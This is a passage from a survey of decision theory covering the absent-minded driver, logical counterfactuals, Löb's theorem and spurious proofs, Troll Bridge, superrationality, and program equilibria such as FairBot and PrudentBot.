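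The functional and evidential versions recommend the same action in each updateless row of the table. MacDermott and colleagues think the updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only in disputed cases such as the smoking lesion. The evidential theory also doesn't need logical interventions. However, they classify Dai's theory as functional because it seems to differ from the updateless evidential theory on the smoking lesion. The updating versions differ more clearly. In XOR blackmail, the evidential agent pays and the functional agent refuses.

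### The absent-minded driver

The problems so far all involve a predictor or a copy. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a problem that involves only a forgetful driver. He is driving home from a bar on a road with two exits. Taking the first is worth 0, taking the second gets him home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

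If he cannot randomise, the best plan he can make in the bar is to drive past every exit, which is worth 1, while taking every exit is worth 0. But when he reaches an exit, knowing that he planned to drive on, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one. Taking the exit then seems worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, so he wants to turn off. If he acts on this, he turns off at the first exit and gets 0. He changes his mind even though he was already certain in the bar that he would reach an exit.

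If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is 4 × p × (1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p². This is highest when p is 2/3, where it equals 4/3. An updateless driver calculates this probability and uses it at both exits. Even Dai's first algorithm is enough here, because the world-program calls S twice with the same input, so there is only one output to choose.

An updating driver can go wrong in a subtler way. With p at 2/3, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so at an exit he might put the chance that it is the first at 60%. Suppose he then reconsiders p, assuming that any change will apply at both exits:

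- 0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

This is highest when p is 1/3, but that choice actually earns him only 1 on average. He mistakenly counts the second exit twice, once as a consequence of his choice at the first exit and again as a place where he might now be.

If he instead considers only his choice at the exit in front of him, and assumes that he drives on with probability 2/3 at the other, driving on is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and turning off is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. This is causal reasoning, because he treats his choice at the other exit as something he cannot now affect.

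### An updating agent who may be the simulated copy

The driver doesn't know which of two identical choices he is making. Similarly, an agent facing Newcomb's problem doesn't know whether she is the real agent or a simulation if the predictor simulates her, as Neal argued for near-perfect predictors. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine to what extent a causal agent who accounts for this uncertainty would follow the policy that was best in advance.

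Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she is the simulation, and that she wants the real agent to be rich even if she is simulated. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill box B. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. One-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. She would still take one box if her credence that she was simulated were only slightly above 0.1%. Unlike a functional agent, she thinks she controls either the act or the prediction, not both.

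The argument also works for counterfactual mugging. In Dai's program, an agent who hears "heads" is either the real agent in the heads run or the predictor's simulation in the tails run. If she gives each possibility a probability of one half, paying is better by 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, which is the difference between the averages of $5,050 and $100.

These probabilities are harder to assign if the predictor doesn't always run a simulation. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor who is right 75% of the time. He tosses a coin, fills box B at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails. An agent planning in advance would take one box, which is worth $750,000, compared with $251,000 for two. "Halfers" and "thirders" disagree about the chance that she is a simulation. Halfers keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and divide it equally between the real agent and the simulation,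 so the chance is 1/4. Thirders give equal weight to each expected copy of the agent, so it is 1/3. A causal agent takes one box on either view.

The absent-minded driver shows why the choice between them can matter. The 60% above is the thirders' figure, and a causal driver who uses it keeps to the best plan. A halfer puts the chance of being at the first exit at 2/3, so driving on looks better to him than turning off. He has reason to keep raising his probability of driving on until it reaches about 74%, which lowers his average payoff from 1.333 to about 1.316.

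In general, the agent chooses an action with probability p, and another person's behaviour depends on p. If that person acts as though sampling the agent's choice a fixed number of times, a causal agent can treat the samples as simulations. In one example, Dorothea plays the prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who takes a drug that stops her forming memories and must choose on each of two awakenings. Each time, Theodora behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so by the thirders' rule Dorothea assigns a probability of 1/7 to being the real one.

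Cooper and colleagues prove that in such cases a causal agent with these beliefs could settle on any policy that is best in advance. They extend the result to any dependence that has a slope at every p, but it doesn't cover dependence that jumps. Nozick's predictor has such a jump, because he leaves box B empty if he expects the agent to toss a coin. For some problems with jumps, no reasonable way of assigning the probabilities works.

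Another limit of the simulation argument is that it shows a causal agent could settle on the best policy, but not that she always will. Suppose a forgetful agent presses a button twice, and gets $100 for pressing button 1 both times, $200 for pressing button 2 both times, and nothing otherwise. If she expects to press button 1 on the other occasion, she has a causal reason to press it now, and she ends up with $100. An updateless agent compares the two policies directly and gets $200.

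### Earlier theories of sticking to a plan

Philosophers had defended sticking to a plan long before 2009. In 1990 Edward McClennen contrasted two kinds of planner. A "sophisticated" planner predicts what she will want later and chooses the best plan she expects to carry out, like the traveller who calculates recursively and dies in the desert. A "resolute" planner adopts the best plan and carries it out because she has resolved to, so the resolute traveller pays her driver. But resolute choice depends on a resolution the agent has actually made. Someone who first hears of counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed has made no such resolution, whereas an updateless agent acts on the plan she would have made beforehand.

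In a 1994 article on assurances and threats, David Gauthier proposed that an agent carrying out a plan should continue as long as she can expect to do better by continuing than if she had never adopted it. The traveller's plan to pay passes this test, because being rescued and paying $1,000 is better than being left in the desert. The plan to pay in counterfactual mugging fails once the coin lands heads, because without the plan the agent would still have her $100. For the same reason, the test does not require anyone to carry out a threat that has failed to deter. Soares and Fallenstein cite Gauthier as a forerunner of policy selection, but his test protects the agent from the known losses that Dai's theory accepts.

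Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010) is the theory closest to Dai's. A cohesive agent makes the choices she would have bound herself to make, given the credences she would have had before getting any evidence. She need not have actually bound herself, and she pays in counterfactual mugging. MacDermott and colleagues report that Meacham deals with self-defeating policies in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem by forbidding them. Whether a cohesive agent cooperates with her twin depends on how she calculates a plan's expected utility, because evaluating plans from an earlier standpoint does not by itself link her choice to her twin's.

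One argument for theories like these is that if a plan is rational to choose, it should be rational to carry out. Schwarz points out that comparing choosing a plan with carrying it out can mislead when being able to choose a whole plan is itself a sign that the agent has worse options. He considers asking only which plan has the highest expected utility, without imagining that the agent can choose it.

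The standpoint from which the agent chooses her policy also has to be early enough. Cooper and colleagues imagine a predictor who forecasts the agent's choice from her DNA at birth. A causal agent who chooses her plan any time after birth will still plan to take both boxes, because by then nothing she does can affect the forecast.

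## What it means for a fixed algorithm to give a different output

Functional and updateless agents compare what would happen if their algorithm gave different outputs. But a deterministic program has only one output on a given input. If a program returns 10, supposing that it returns 5 is like supposing that 7 + 5 is 13. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so "if the program returned 5, the agent would get $5" is true, but so is "if the program returned 5, the agent would get a million dollars".

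transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court*, turns this into a story. A delivery robot takes an hour to bring a pizza, and the customer sues because a shorter route would have taken 15 minutes. The robot replies that the customer's route would have taken six hours. Nobody can check either claim against what happened, because the robot didn't go that way. And since the robot is deterministic, its going that way is logically impossible, so classical logic counts both claims as true.

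Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. Some seem much better than others. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The conditional "if P = NP were true, the internet's cryptography would fail" would still seem right after someone had proved that P and NP differ. Yet the principle of explosion makes the opposite conditional equally provable. A decision theory that uses logical counterfactuals needs a way to tell good counterpossibles from bad ones.

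One of the two attempts to define what it means for a fixed algorithm to give a different output uses a graph like the one in the functional decision rule. This graph is hard to construct because a detailed description of the world lists transistors or particles, not algorithms. The agent must work out which physical processes carry out her algorithm, even if someone has rewritten it in another programming language. She must also know how changing her output would affect other algorithms. Suppose her opponent in a prisoner's dilemma does what she does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The payoffs are 3 for exploiting him, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. But if he acts on a rough model of her that doesn't refer to her algorithm, the theory does not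 determine how much his choice would change with hers.

### An agent that searches for proofs

Their other attempt needs no graph, because the environment is itself a program with the agent inside it. Let A() be the agent's output and E() the outcome that the environment program computes. The agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs:

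1. Start with the best possible outcome, o.
2. For each action a in turn, check whether there is a proof of "if A() = a, then E() = o". If there is, return a.
3. If no action passes, repeat step 2 with the next-best outcome.
4. If the outcomes run out, return the first action on the list.

In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact twin, the agent first looks for a way to get a payoff of 3. It finds no proof that cooperating or defecting gets 3, since the twin always does the same as the agent. It then looks for a way to get 2, finds a proof that cooperating does, and cooperates. It doesn't have to locate its twin beforehand, because any proof about the outcome accounts for every copy of the agent in the environment, even one that is hard to recognize in the code.

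The procedure defines the best action but isn't a practical algorithm, since no computer can always tell whether a proof exists. There may also be no suitable proof, for example if the environment is random or contains other agents who are searching for proofs about this agent.

The procedure can also give badly wrong answers when it assesses a different program. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes of 3, 2 and 1, and the program always returns Low. There is a proof that this program doesn't return Med, so by the principle of explosion there is also a proof that if it returned Med, the outcome would be 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it picks Med as the best action. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether such a program is an agent at all, or whether a rock with "Low" written on it would be one too.

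### How an agent can prove that $10 is worth nothing

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about the money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that knows its own source code and that of its universe, U(), which pays whatever amount the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of this form, where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10:

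- if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y

If the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though one would expect it to find no such proof.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P mean "P is provable". Löb's theorem states that if a theory can prove □P → P, it can prove P. A consistent theory can therefore prove □P → P only for statements P that it can prove anyway, even though □P → P means only that a proof of P can be trusted.

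The theorem's proof uses a self-referential sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. The theory then proves "if S is provable, then P". It also proves that S is provable, because the proof of S can be checked within the theory, and therefore it proves P. This shows that □S → □P. Adding the assumption that □P → P gives □S → P, which is equivalent to S. The theory has now proved S, so S is provable, and P follows.

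To apply the theorem to the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0":

1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent eventually finds a proof, and because 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
2. The universe then pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is also true, because classical logic counts a conditional as true if its "if" clause is false.
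4. So if P is provable, it is true. Steps 1 to 3 use only the source code, so the agent's theory can prove □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although every step is logically correct. Once the agent takes the $5, "A() = 10" is false, so "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" are both true. The agent goes wrong by treating the first as information about what the $10 is worth. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the agent makes the proof's conclusion true by trusting the proof.

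Stopping the search at a fixed proof length doesn't help either, because *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a bounded form of Löb's theorem that applies to such searches once the limit is high enough. The theorem can also be useful. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), it allows programs that read each other's code to cooperate.

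The agent's default of taking the $10 made the example easier to construct, but other designs have the same weakness. Suppose an agent searches through short proofs first and acts on the first one that gives a value for each action. In this simple universe it takes the $10, because the honest proof is very short. But someone could rewrite the universe's code so that the same payoffs are harder to work out, which would lengthen the honest proof but leave the spurious one about the same length. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) adds that the agent would act on a spurious proof supplied by an adversary just as if it had found the proof itself.

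Another way to block the spurious proof is to weaken the agent's logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to self-referential sentences and three conditions: the agent can combine what it has proved, it can prove that it has proved something, and it can prove every theorem. Most standard logics of knowledge and belief meet these three conditions and also assume that what an agent knows is true or that its beliefs are consistent, so they become inconsistent once they allow self-reference. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this. Even with a weaker logic, the agent would need a way to judge what would have happened if it had acted differently.

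### Acting against any proof of one's own choice

The usual repair is the chicken rule, which makes the agent take any action that it proves it will not take. Suppose the five-and-ten agent applies this rule first. It can prove from the universe's code that taking the $10 pays $10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 pays nothing, it could combine the two proofs to show that it will not take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, so it would have proved something false from its axioms. Therefore, if the axioms are sound and the agent searches for long enough, it never finds the spurious proof.

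Soares and Fallenstein's procedure doesn't need a separate rule when the agent applies it to itself, because the procedure checks the best outcome first. If there were a proof that the agent doesn't take action a, the principle of explosion would give a proof that a leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take either a, which contradicts the first proof, or another action it had proved would lead to the best outcome. So if the axioms are sound, a spurious proof never makes the agent's outcome worse. Soares and Fallenstein credit this result to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

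The protection covers only an agent that is reasoning about itself, so the procedure still gives the wrong result for the program that always returns Low. It also works by preventing the agent from predicting its own choice, which leaves open how the world would have differed if a program had returned something else.

### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

An agent that cannot prove what its actions lead to might still assign probabilities to the possible results. Ordinary probability theory is little help, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. An agent that knew its own source code would be certain of its action and could not condition on any other. It could be uncertain about its hardware instead, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that this often fails. If the agent is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still go through within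 that 95%. Doubts about its hardware also bring back the earlier cosmic ray problem.

Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that the agent has not yet proved or refuted. It treats each statement as a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the agent's probability. The prices must not let any efficient trading strategy make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses. Until the agent works out a program's output, it can therefore give each possible output a probability between 0 and 1.

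These probabilities can still be wrong about actions the agent doesn't take. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a five-and-ten agent that chooses by logical induction. If it always takes the $5, it never observes what taking the $10 would have paid, so no trader makes money by correcting a price that is too low.

One remedy is to have the agent occasionally take each action at random, at moments it cannot predict. It would soon learn that taking the $10 yields $10. But random choices only show what happens when an action is unpredictable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A rare random theft might profit the guard, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but someone who stole as a matter of policy would not get the job.

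Newcomb's problem raises the same difficulty if the predictor can't foresee random choices. An agent who normally takes both boxes finds box B empty when she randomly takes only that box. An agent who normally takes one box gets $1,001,000 when she randomly takes both. Either agent, if she learns only from these experiments, will conclude that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, as a causal agent does. Random exploration therefore corrects the error in the five-and-ten problem by removing the correlation that functional decision theory is meant to take into account.

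### The Troll Bridge problem

Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which the chicken rule causes the trouble. An agent can stay, which is worth 0, or cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if the bridge holds and −10 if a troll blows it up. The agent gives probability 1 to anything it can prove. If it gives probability 0 to one of its actions, the chicken rule makes it take that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value, and it stays if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

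As long as the agent's logic is consistent, the rule never makes it cross, so the bridge is safe. The agent stays where it is anyway:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
2. If it crosses despite this, the chicken rule must have made it cross, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing does lead to −10.
3. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing leads to −10. The agent can prove this from its own code and the troll's.
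4. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof that crossing leads to −10. The agent is therefore certain that crossing would be a disaster, and it stays.

If the agent had thought an explosion possible but not certain, it would have crossed whenever it put the chance below 50%. But the proof makes the agent certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, so it would refuse to cross even if the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001. An agent that learns by logical induction and random exploration may cross safely many times, then find the proof and stop crossing.

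Some defend the agent's reasoning on the grounds that an observer who knew its code and saw it cross would be right to conclude that its logic was inconsistent and that the bridge would blow up. This is a good defence of an agent that acts only on proofs, because a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. The defence is less convincing for an agent that can weigh risks. That agent treats crossing as a sign that its logic is inconsistent, much as an evidential agent treats smoking as a sign of the lesion, even though crossing would not cause the inconsistency.

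Changing the kind of logical induction may not be enough. According to *passing troll bridge*, a version that assigns 100% probability to a statement as soon as it is proved will probably refuse to cross, and the standard version has a loophole that appears to allow the same failure. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* discusses agents that follow logic more loosely, but looks for one that crosses while fully respecting proofs. One easy way to get this is to use some kind of counterfactual instead of conditioning, so that the agent can hold the consistency of her logic fixed while she considers crossing. Troll Bridge is therefore an argument for having logical counterfactuals, but it doesn't show how to construct them.

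### Supposing that the agent had a different algorithm

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that most agents don't need counterpossibles to follow functional decision theory. His argument depends on an ambiguity in phrases like "the agent's algorithm", which can mean the particular function the agent uses or whichever function it uses in the situation described. The number of planets might have been nine, although the number eight could not have been nine. Similarly, the agent might have used a function with a different output, although no particular function could have had a different output. "If my algorithm recommended one box" can therefore describe a possible situation in which whichever algorithm the agent uses recommends one box.

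Kocurek says that this reading, which philosophers call *de dicto*, still supports taking one box and smoking. It also suits most people, who don't know exactly which algorithm they follow. The impossible reading, called *de re*, matters only if the agent is certain that she would have the same algorithm even if its output were different. An AI with access to its own source code might be certain of this, and so might a decision theorist completely committed to one theory. This exception matters because Yudkowsky and Soares developed their theory largely with such AIs in mind.

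The *de dicto* reading makes Newcomb's problem easier to handle, but it may also give up cooperation with a twin, which Kocurek does not discuss. If an agent supposes that she had been running a different program, a predictor who examined her would have seen that program. But a twin on another machine would still be running the old one, unless she also supposes that whoever installed both programs had chosen differently. MacDermott and colleagues found the same difference between changing a rule in the agent's own machine and changing it wherever it runs.

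Schwarz worried that agents who do need counterpossibles would break the rules of probability when they suppose something impossible. If an agent supposes that A is both true and false, she seems to give probability 1 to both A and not-A, but these probabilities must add up to 1. Kocurek answers by distinguishing the "not" in the agent's own reasoning from the classical "not" that a theorist uses to describe her. The rules of probability apply to the theorist's "not", so they can hold even when the agent supposes something that classical logic rules out.

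On Kocurek's account, an agent who supposes something impossible is considering other ways to interpret her words. To evaluate "if this function returned 5, the box would be full", she looks for interpretations and possible situations that make "this function returns 5" true, and checks whether the box is full in them. This explains how she could reason about a contradiction without everything following from it. Only some of the many interpretations are reasonable, and Kocurek says that context determines which ones, and that the problem "lingers". He also suggests that AIs could learn by trial which graphs or rankings of possibilities earn them the most. He is a causal decision theorist and grants functional decision theory's verdicts only for the sake of argument. His account shows that the theory can be coherent, but it doesn't yet give the theory a definite answer in a new case.

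### Whether the counterfactuals exist

In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata (2026), argues that functional decision theory is ill-defined and that nobody can adequately formalise it, because it needs what she calls computational logical counterfactuals, which she says do not exist. These counterfactuals suppose that a program does something other than what it really does, for example that it returns 5 when it really returns 10, or something that provably implies such a difference.

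Taylor assumes a consistent mathematical theory that can prove every true statement about what a program returns. If a program returns 10, the theory proves that it does, so adding the assumption that it returns 5 produces a contradiction. Avoiding the contradiction requires dropping some of the theory's axioms or rules. The program's code does not determine which ones to drop, and different choices could give different answers about what the predictor would have done. The burden of proof is therefore on those who think a good choice exists, though the argument doesn't prove that none does. Taylor also defends the weaker claim that the problem is difficult and philosophical.

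She is responding in part to Yudkowsky and Soares, who called the difficulty of constructing the graph "technical rather than philosophical". The example of P = NP gives them some support, since mathematicians agree about what would follow from many claims that may turn out to be impossible. But their agreement about familiar cases doesn't show how to handle new ones. Soares and Fallenstein were less confident in 2015, when they wrote that it was not clear whether their questions about programs that violate the laws of logic were even meaningful.

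Another reply is that an agent can condition on her output. Before she has worked out what she will do, each output has some probability above zero, so she isn't supposing anything she knows to be impossible. Taylor leaves room for this reply by limiting her criticism to the 2017 theory and excluding updateless decision theory and the logical version of evidential decision theory. But an agent who conditions has to deal with Troll Bridge, and she may refuse to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Someone who adopts this reply can still recommend one-boxing and cooperating with a twin, but gives up the claim that functional decision theory improves on conditioning by ignoring misleading correlations.

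*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Chris_Leong, 2019) proposed that the agent needs only to forget, or pretend to forget, what determines her own output. If her function f really returns a, she can consider returning b by imagining a similar function that does return b and putting it in place of f everywhere that depends on f. Each situation she considers is then consistent, because she never supposes that f itself returns b. In the five-and-ten problem, she forgets everything about herself except that she takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Her expected payoff is 5p + 10 × (1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p = 0, so she takes the $10. On this view, the chicken rule is a trick that lets an agent act as though she had forgotten her choice.

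The agent has to forget the right things. Suppose taking one box leads to a further choice between $1,000 and $2,000, while taking both leads to a choice between nothing and $10 million. If she forgets that she prefers more money, she can't tell how much either option is worth. Leong solves this by evaluating a policy that covers all the choices together, but has no general rule for what to forget or for how similar the substitute function must be. Demski and Garrabrant raise a related difficulty. Anyone who imagines putting a different agent into a problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, and how to do that is most of what needs to be worked out.

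Leong accepts that an agent's knowledge partly determines what depends on her choice. Suppose a predictor tells one person that another will choose A, and tells the other that their choices will match. He knows that both will choose A after hearing this, so he has told both the truth. The first person treats the other's choice as fixed, while the second treats the first's choice as linked to her own. If Leong is right, an agent can have a definite way to choose even if Taylor is correct that there is no fact about how the world would have differed had a program given a different output. But then two agents who run the same program and face the same twin could correctly reach different conclusions about whether their choice affects what the twin does.

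## Agents that reason alike and the bargains and threats between them

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent who counts the correlation between her choice and her twin's cooperates. Few people ever face an exact copy of themselves, but Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argues that players don't need to be copies. They only need to be rational and to rely on one another's rationality. In 1983 he tested this on twenty friends. Each sent him one letter, C to cooperate or D to defect, which he used as that friend's move against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs to the player choosing the row were:

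| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3 | $0 |
| Defect | $5 | $1 |

If everyone cooperated, each player would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. Hofstadter reasoned that if logic alone settles the question, all rational players will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 both get 39. Then either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and each player gets more if everyone cooperates. He called players who reason this way, and count on the others to do so, superrational.

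Fourteen friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. Most of the cooperators had reasons other than Hofstadter's argument, and one had tossed a coin. Scott Buresh came closest to the argument. He assumed that the others thought as he did, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and concluded that about a third of them would. But he treated that number as fixed and defected, which pays more however many others cooperate.

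Hofstadter's step from "logic tells me to cooperate" to "logic tells everyone to cooperate" is valid only if the players' positions are exactly symmetric. If their options or payoffs differ, the same logic may lead them to different answers, and "the same choice" may be undefined. Demski notes that Hofstadter never published a full theory and worked mainly from examples such as the prisoner's dilemma.

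### How similar the players must be

Suppose an agent thinks that, whatever she chooses, the other player will make the same choice with probability p. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. With the payoffs that match Newcomb's problem, the cutoff was only 50.05%, because defecting added so little.

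Two players can also make the same choice by coincidence. Suppose that with probability s the other player reasons just as the agent does, and that otherwise he cooperates with a fixed probability c. Cooperating is then better when s is above (1 + c)/(3 + c). If c is 30%, the rate among Hofstadter's friends, the cutoff is about 39%. The cutoff rises with c, from one third when the other kind of player never cooperates to one half when he always does, because the agent gains more by defecting against a more cooperative player.

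Similarity does not always help players cooperate. The mathematician Bob Wolf, who had argued for defecting, invented a game in which twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. Those who refrain get $1,000 each if nobody pushes, and otherwise nothing. If each of the other nineteen has an independent 5% chance of pushing, refraining pays about $377 on average (0.95¹⁹ × $1,000). Refraining remains the better choice until that chance reaches about 11%. But a player who notices herself hesitating has evidence that the others are hesitating too, which gives her more reason to push. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt", and thought that cleverer players would succumb to it faster.

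### Programs that read each other's code

Hofstadter's friends had to guess how the others reasoned, but a program that has its opponent's source code can check. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium for this situation. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program before choosing. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

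The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), even an irrelevant comment in one copy would make both defect. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

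FairBot, from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoids both problems. It cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, so one might expect them to defect. In fact they cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates and B the statement that the second does, with □ again marking what is provable:

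1. The first program's code gives □B → A, and the second's gives □A → B.
2. Together these give (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so both cooperate.

The derivation depends only on what the programs do, so they can be written in different languages. If arithmetic is sound, FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But FairBot does cooperate with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and with Hofstadter's payoffs this earns it $2 less than defecting would.

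PrudentBot adds a second test. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it, but FairBot and PrudentBot pass. To show that FairBot passes, PrudentBot must prove that arithmetic contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent arithmetic would contain such a proof, and arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds consistency as an axiom for this test. Without that axiom, PrudentBot could not cooperate with itself.

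Neither program is best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma", which introduced PrudentBot, describes such opponents as unlikely to arise naturally. It presents its theorems as proof that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

Programs can also cooperate without proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a version of FairBot that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. The chain of simulations therefore eventually ends. Someone who submitted DefectBot against it would average $1 + 4ε, less than the $3 from mutual cooperation if ε is below one half.

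FairBot looks only for a reason to cooperate, so it would cooperate with everyone if arithmetic were inconsistent and could prove anything. transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search*, posted a more even-handed version on 3 December. It looks for two proofs at once and acts on the first it finds:

- It cooperates if it proves that there is a proof of its opponent's cooperation.
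- It defects if it proves that a proof of its opponent's defection comes before any proof of its own.

The program cooperates with itself and defects against DefectBot, but like FairBot it fails to exploit CooperateBot. It has no default action, so it runs forever against an opponent for which neither proof exists. If arithmetic were inconsistent, its choice would depend on the order of the proof search. The author found the two conditions by brute-force search and has no rationale for them. The search software ran out of time on the case of two copies of the program, and the AI model Claude supplied the missing lemma.

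### Agents that learn from their own actions

Players rarely get to read each other's code. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe agents who can instead learn how similar they are. A standard learning agent has beliefs about her environment, and treats her own policy as something outside it. An embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes both her policy and everyone else's. She therefore updates on her own actions as well as on what she observes:

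- ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a)

Here h is the history so far, a is her next action, and e is what she observes after it. The sum runs over universes λ, and w is the weight she gives each one. Because w depends on a, cooperating can shift weight towards universes in which a similar agent also cooperates. No universe on her list has a causal link between the two simultaneous actions. They are linked only in her beliefs, so she reasons as an evidential agent does.

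Meulemans and colleagues call a set of policies and beliefs a subjective embedded equilibrium if each agent's policy is the best one according to her own beliefs, including what she infers about the others from her own actions, and if those beliefs correctly predict what happens. They prove that embedded agents get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games where everyone sees all past actions. The proof requires each agent to give some weight to the true universe from the start and never to rule out any of her own actions beforehand.

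This theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, which the paper proves only for particular beliefs. In its example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. The payoffs are 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Each agent initially gives probability α to the other being a copy of her. If the other isn't a copy, she thinks its policy is drawn independently from the same distribution as her own.

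With these payoffs, cooperating gains 1 against a copy and loses 1 against anyone else, so the agent cooperates once she thinks her opponent is more likely than not to be a copy. Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect in every round so far against an opponent who also defects. After a run of mutual defection, the probability that the opponent is a copy is α/(α + (1 − α) × m), which exceeds one half when α is above m/(1 + m). If α is 10%, the agents defect until m falls below 1/9 and then cooperate forever. If they give so much weight to policies of permanent defection that m never falls that far, they always defect, which is also an equilibrium.

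Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α because a universe with two copies of one agent is simpler to describe than a universe with two different agents. But an agent who always cooperates never finds out what would have happened if she had defected, so her belief that the other player would have defected too can sustain cooperation without ever being tested. Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded equilibrium, in which all the agents share one account of how their policies are related and use it to judge what would happen if one of them deviated. This makes the agents' beliefs agree, but someone still has to supply the account.

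### Equilibria without independent choices

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, no player can gain by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. The only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, drops the assumption that the other player's choice stays fixed. His equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over both players' actions. Every action that a player might take must have the highest expected utility conditional on her taking it. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, one example is:

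| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Ann defects | 12.5% | 37.5% |

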